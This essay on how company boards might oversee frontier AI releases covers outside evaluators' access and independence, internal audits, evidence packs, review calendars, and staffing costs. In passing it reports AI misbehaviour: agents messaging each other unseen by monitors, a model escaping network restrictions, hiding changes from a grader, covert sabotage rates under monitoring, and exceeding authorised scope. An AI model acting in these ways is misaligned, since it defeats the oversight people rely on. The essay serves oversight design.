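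Critics object that these terms are far from what Altman promised. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI dismissed along with Korbak, wrote that he had seen outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and scope. He asked colleagues why they were having such conversations at all, given Altman's public pledge. OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

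The critics are right about the messages. An assessor who could search Slack in May might have found staff commenting on the messages the agents sent each other, but an assessor who could only request specific records would have had to suspect the problem first.

OpenAI has a reason for caution. Developers worry that assessors could take secrets to a rival or have them stolen. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though its *Updates* says METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Having assessors work on company laptops that stay in the building, as in the summer pilot, would remove much of this risk without limiting what they can read.

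### Anthropic's employee-like access

Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR access close to that of an employee. The six members have company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the design (architecture) of Anthropic's models.

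Korbak and colleagues warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, and they want limits on architectures that would make monitoring impossible. The exception for architecture could become important if Anthropic adopted a design that hid more of a model's reasoning, because METR might need to understand that design to judge what the monitors could still catch. A director could inspect the design records, or ask the company to let one specialist read them.

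Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it has defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has weaker rights and needs approval to publish. METR says it lacks expertise in those weapons, so it can't make up for anything SecureBio has to leave out. Anthropic plans to consider broader rights for SecureBio after the review, but its board and trust can ask for the complete review now.

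Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and predicted that the team would use most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents. He may be too pessimistic, since METR can choose a few questions and ignore the rest. But bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement.

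### What METR learned about Anthropic's research, and what others can read

METR completed another large project at Anthropic this autumn on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that this work began earlier and was separate from the embedded evaluations (reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on test scores, computing power and staffing. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

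METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

This project shows how good outside assessors can help a board. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR estimated 1.9 times, and explained that its figure was higher because it had data on models Anthropic had not yet released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up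 individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. A director who heard only about the polls could have badly overestimated the acceleration.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this project, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team's reports. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

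In September, Cotra had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) against relying on an assessor's private judgement. She argued that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for anyone simply to "verify" a company's claims, and that people can't develop safety standards from evidence they never see. METR's report supports her point. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

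McCandlish gives a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but that argument doesn't justify keeping it from Anthropic's directors and trustees. They could read the unredacted report and pay a second specialist to examine the most disputed parts.

### Whether assessors soften their findings

Anthropic thinks its evaluators should own none of its shares and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Developers give METR free tokens, the units they charge for when people use their models, but it could presumably buy its own if it had to.

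But it could not buy access to an unreleased model. Apollo is in the same position, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol among its work for OpenAI. An assessor that hopes to test the next model has some reason to call a serious problem a "limitation" or to accept a narrower question.

Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. TheZvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. A board committee that wanted to rely on Goodfire could ask both companies to rule out a sale for a few years.

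METR's record at Anthropic is fairly reassuring. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic still gave METR far more access a few months later. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

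In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The relationship would face a harder test if METR concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a model. Outsiders also can't see what an assessor chose to leave out of its report, or which assessors a developer decided not to invite.

An earlier METR report shows why a board should ask for stricter terms than those for a public report. OpenAI reviewed METR's evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, and METR removed some details, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, one of the METR staff involved, said the changes did not affect the conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable for a public report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". A report that a board uses to approve a release does serve as formal oversight, so the same reasoning wouldn't justify letting managers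 review it first.

The committee could instead appoint the assessor for two years, covering every major model in that period, and bar managers from ending the agreement without its consent. It would agree the scope with the assessor and pay any fee from its own budget. It would receive the first draft on the same day as management, then a copy marking every later change, so that managers could still correct errors but members would see the corrections.

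A weakness of these terms is that an assessor could start telling the committee what it wants to hear. Directors eager to release a model might dislike bad news as much as the chief executive would. A right to publish, with redactions only on agreed grounds, gives the assessor some protection from both.

### Internal audit and yearly outside audits

Employees may be better than outside assessors at checking whether a company follows its own rules. Many listed companies have an internal audit department for this. Its head usually reports to the board's audit committee, which approves the department's budget and work plan and has a say in hiring and dismissing the head. An executive handles the department's day-to-day administration.

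An internal auditor works at the company all year and doesn't have to negotiate for access to its Slack. In June 2026, for example, an internal auditor at OpenAI could have compared a list of all evaluations with a list of those covered by the reasoning monitors. This would have required no knowledge of how models reason, and might have exposed the gap in coverage before the attack on Hugging Face.

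But internal auditors also have careers, and often shares, in the company they check. Few have tested a frontier model, so they might confirm that staff ran an evaluation without noticing that it was poor. An outside assessor could review its quality. The signatories of the White House Accord have promised both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator. Whom each reports to also matters. At Davis-Besse, quality assurance staff warned senior managers in 1999, but the managers did little about it.

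Illinois law SB 315, one of four sets of rules for frontier developers that METR's *Notes* lists, requires annual independent audits from 2028. A developer can't cancel a legally required audit because the last one was embarrassing, but it may still be able to choose a more lenient auditor the following year. If the law leaves that choice to the company, a board committee should control it.

Annual audits come too late to inform most releases. An auditor might not examine a decision like the one to release Astra until many months afterward. The audit would be more useful for testing the committee's other sources. If it uncovers a breach that neither internal audit nor the embedded assessors reported, committee members should find out why before relying on those sources for the next model.

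## Planning a pre-release review: papers, hours and people

An outside assessor's report helps a committee only if it arrives before the decision and members have time to read it. Suppose a developer assigns five part-time directors to review each major model, with four staff who work only for them. The committee has to decide which papers to request and when, and estimate how many hours the work will take.

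### The evidence pack

A system card arrives too late for a pre-release review, and it can be very long. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (ypyl, 2026) lists that model's card at 212 pages, and Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* lists the joint card for those two models at 319. By comparison, the average board pack, which has to cover a whole organisation's business, was 220 pages in 2025, according to the Chartered Governance Institute.

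Members would do better with a pack of about 200 pages written for the decision. The page counts below are assumptions.

| Document | What it should contain | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | The tests, model version, settings and thresholds, with the date on which staff fixed them and every later change | 15 |
| Results | Scores, with an index that lets members request the raw results behind each one | 60 |
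| Failed and abandoned tests | Every test that staff started but did not finish or report, with the reason | 15 |
| Dissenting staff views | Statements that managers can't edit | 10 |
| Outside reports | The full text, as the assessors first submitted it | 80 |
| Open incidents | What happened, what staff still don't know, and which models it could affect | 15 |
| Recommendation | Management's advice, and the results that would change it | 5 |

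Without a fixed plan, staff can choose which results to report after seeing them. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model four times out of five. If staff run it three times, the model has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of passing at least once. A pack that reported only that pass would be misleading, so the list of abandoned tests should include repeat runs.

Members can also check the reported settings against the plan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 originally gave a limit of a million tokens for one test. Six days later, Anthropic corrected the reported limit to an unlimited budget.

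Members may request raw results weeks after a test, so nobody should be able to alter them in the meantime. OpenAI has recommended storing agents' transcripts in a tamper-proof form, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Dissent is worth recording in a separate document because managers may tone it down. In a survey by Board Intelligence, a company that sells board-reporting software, 42% of directors thought management was not upfront enough about bad news. Staff doubts can also change a decision. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its researchers raised.

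An incident with one model can affect how members should interpret clean results for another. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cyber tests. It has since given the same rating to newer models, including the small Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic also gives a good example of a result that would change a recommendation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a test built from engineering problems Anthropic's staff had solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. A committee should ask when staff chose the 85% figure and what they would recommend if the next model scored 80%.

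### A calendar counted back from release

Members need to know the last day they can ask for more data and still get it in time. In this example, they decide three working days before release so that engineers have time to act on a refusal or a new condition. Members need two days with the final papers before deciding, and their staff need two days before that to check any new data. If rerunning a test takes five days, the last day to request it is 3 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 12 working days before release. If the data is in existing records that take a day to supply, the last day is 8 working days before release.

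| Working days before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 45 | The committee agrees the test plan and the results that would count against release |
| 40 | Outside evaluators receive the model |
| 20 | Outside evaluators finish testing |
| 17 | Members receive the evidence pack |
| 13 | Members question the testers and any staff who disagree |
| 12 | Last day to request a rerun |
| 8 | Last day to request existing records |
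| 7 | Management delivers the new data |
| 5 | Members receive the final papers, with their staff's comments |
| 3 | Members decide and record their reasons |
| 0 | Release |

The evaluators' 20 days match the period in the EU's code of practice. A new test that takes 20 days has to go into the original plan, because the last day to request it would be 27 working days before release, ten days before members see the pack. If engineers change the model after the pack arrives, staff should repeat the affected tests and move the release date.

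This calendar would have worked badly for Astra, because OpenAI first warned of a Critical rating only four weeks before the release. A committee told of the warning the next morning would have had until August 18 to request a rerun, but would have had to decide on August 31, a day before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

### Hours for each member

We assume each member has 40 hours for each release. Reading 200 pages at three minutes a page takes ten hours, and reading 60 transcripts at ten minutes each takes another ten. The remaining 20 hours include three for the test plan, seven for talking to testers and staff, six for meetings, and four for writing questions and a reasoned view.

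If the five members each read a different random sample, they cover 300 transcripts together. If they find no sign of a problem they would recognise, it probably affects fewer than about 1% of the full set.

Three minutes a page is slow for a board director. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) cites a study by practitioners in which directors of large companies spent three to four hours on packs of about 600 pages. Roughly 20 seconds a page is enough to skim the headings but not to notice that staff changed a scoring rule.

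Six major releases a year is also an assumption. From February to October 2026, Anthropic released at least ten models or pairs of models. It judged five of these no more capable than a model it already had, so a committee could have given them a shorter review. That leaves five full reviews by October, so six for the year is a reasonable planning figure.

At 40 hours a release, each member needs 240 hours a year for reviews, plus time for any incidents. In a survey by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, public company directors averaged 321 hours a year on all duties for their most complex board, though only 95 directors supplied figures. The firm's 2024 survey gave an average of 242 hours. A member would spend about as long on model reviews as some directors spend on all their work for a board, and would still have the board's other business to do.

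Audit committee work also usually takes less time than the 20 hours a month that model reviews would take. In the larger survey, only 18% of public company directors spent ten or more hours a month on it.

Reviewing incidents could add as much work as a seventh release. A member who spent half an hour on each of 80 incidents, roughly the number that California alleges at OpenAI, would need 40 hours. A developer should therefore look for members without another demanding job, or hire enough staff to take over some of the reading.

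### Staff and cost

Four staff who each work 1,600 hours a year have 6,400 hours between them, or about 1,070 for each of six releases. METR's study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly 850 hours at the same working pace. The committee's staff could do one project of that size for each release and have about 220 hours per release left for everything else.

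The table varies the inputs. A short review takes a quarter of the time of a full one.

| Case | Hours a year for each member | Staff hours for each full review |
|---|---|---|
| Six full reviews, 40 hours each, four staff | 240 | 1,067 |
| Ten full reviews | 400 | 640 |
| Six full reviews and four short ones | 280 | 914 |
| Six full reviews, with staff reading the transcripts for members | 180 | 1,067 |
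| Six full reviews, with a fifth of staff time kept for incidents | 240 | 853 |
| Six full reviews, two staff | 240 | 533 |

Annual averages also understate the workload in the busiest months. Anthropic's system cards are dated May 28 for Opus 4.8, June 9 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 30 for Sonnet 5 and July 24 for Opus 5. Four staff can provide about 1,000 hours in those eight weeks, or about 330 for each of the three later releases. Short reviews for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 would help, but the committee might still need to borrow evaluators from an outside group.

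The money is easier to find. Median pay for an S&P 500 director was about $325,000 in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board of Director Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*. Paying five members twice that, because of the extra hours, would cost $3.25 million. If each evaluation researcher costs $1 million a year, including benefits and equipment, and computing and outside tests cost $4 million, the total is about $11 million.

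If we also assume that the developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, this total is less than 0.06% of it. Doubling the cost of every item would raise the share to little more than 0.1%.

### Using AI tools to shorten the reading

AI tools could reduce these hours. Anthropic used a model to check about 4,100 test sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need about 680 hours, nearly two-thirds of the staff time for one release.

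But members may not notice the tools' mistakes, for example when a retired lawyer asks a model to explain a biology evaluation. Expert testers found that Opus 5.5 made scientific errors that users without expertise in the subject missed, and that it sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts.

Summaries can also leave out the most important fact. In one test, Anthropic gave models records of coding sessions in which Claude had hidden changes from an automated grader, and asked them to summarize the work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time, so about one summary in 26 omitted them.

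Using AI to find passages is safer than using it to interpret them. A tool can compare the test plan with the results, list every missing test, or search thousands of transcripts for attempts to get passwords. Members or staff should open the original record before relying on the answer. Staff should also use a tool from another company, inside the developer's secure system, because the developer's own model may share the faults of the model under review.

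Staff can estimate how much a tool misses by planting known problems in the transcripts. If it finds 18 of 20, its detection rate is about 90%. If it also finds 45 real problems, that suggests there are about 50 in total. But real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones, so staff should also read a random sample of the transcripts the tool did not flag. If a sample of 300 from 4,000 unflagged transcripts contains no problems, up to about 40 of the 4,000 could still have one.

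Shapira and colleagues argue that AI monitoring will produce more warnings than a board has time to discuss, and that shareholders' lawyers could later claim the directors ignored the warnings they didn't discuss. The committee should therefore agree in advance which kinds of warning its staff can close on their own.

### Does review slow releases?

A pre-release review does slow releases. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, OpenAI acknowledged in November that its new process for building a safety argument during training slows releases, but said it could proceed with more confidence. Most of the calendar above overlaps with testing that a careful developer would do anyway. If managers would otherwise release a model five working days after finishing the pack, the committee's review adds 12 working days.

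Unplanned stops also take time. After a model in training got around network restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. That stop affected several models, rather than the single model a planned review holds up. But a release review might not have caught the network fault, so this doesn't prove that reviews save time overall.

Delaying a release can also make users less safe. In a test where attackers hid instructions in emails and web pages, they succeeded within 15 attempts 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. A month's delay would have kept customers on the older model for that much longer.

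This is a good argument for short reviews of models that are less capable than one the committee has already reviewed. The committee itself should still approve each short review, just as nuclear committees checked decisions that a change raised no new safety question. A smaller model can still misbehave. In one test of whether a model could secretly do something harmful during an assigned job, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor could not see its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5.

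### Signs of a failing review

Papers that arrive the night before a meeting are a warning sign, but late papers are common and may only mean that managers are disorganised. In Board Intelligence's survey, 55% of directors received their packs less than five working days ahead, and 20% rarely or never got them on time. The committee is failing if it votes anyway, so its rules should postpone the decision by a day for every day the pack is late.

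If members have made no requests for data after several releases, they are probably accepting whatever management sends. If the log shows that management granted every request, managers may be very open, or members may be asking only for things that nobody minds giving them. The chair can check by asking staff what they wanted to see but did not request.

Members should also worry if the same executive presents every model. A good presenter learns which doubts upset the committee and may start to leave them out. The people who ran the tests, including at least one who disagrees with the recommendation, should present some of the results.

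It takes longer to learn anything from the fact that no decisions have changed. If a careful review would change something in one release out of five, such as the date, a safeguard or the number of tests, the chance of no changes in six releases is 0.8⁶, or 26%. A first year with six releases and no changes is therefore weak evidence that the review is failing. After 12 releases, the chance falls to 7%.

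OpenAI's explanation for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra includes some of the detail that a record of a changed decision needs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and making it persist with difficult tasks. Jain did not say in the published comments whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay or learned of it afterwards. A committee's own minutes should record that too.
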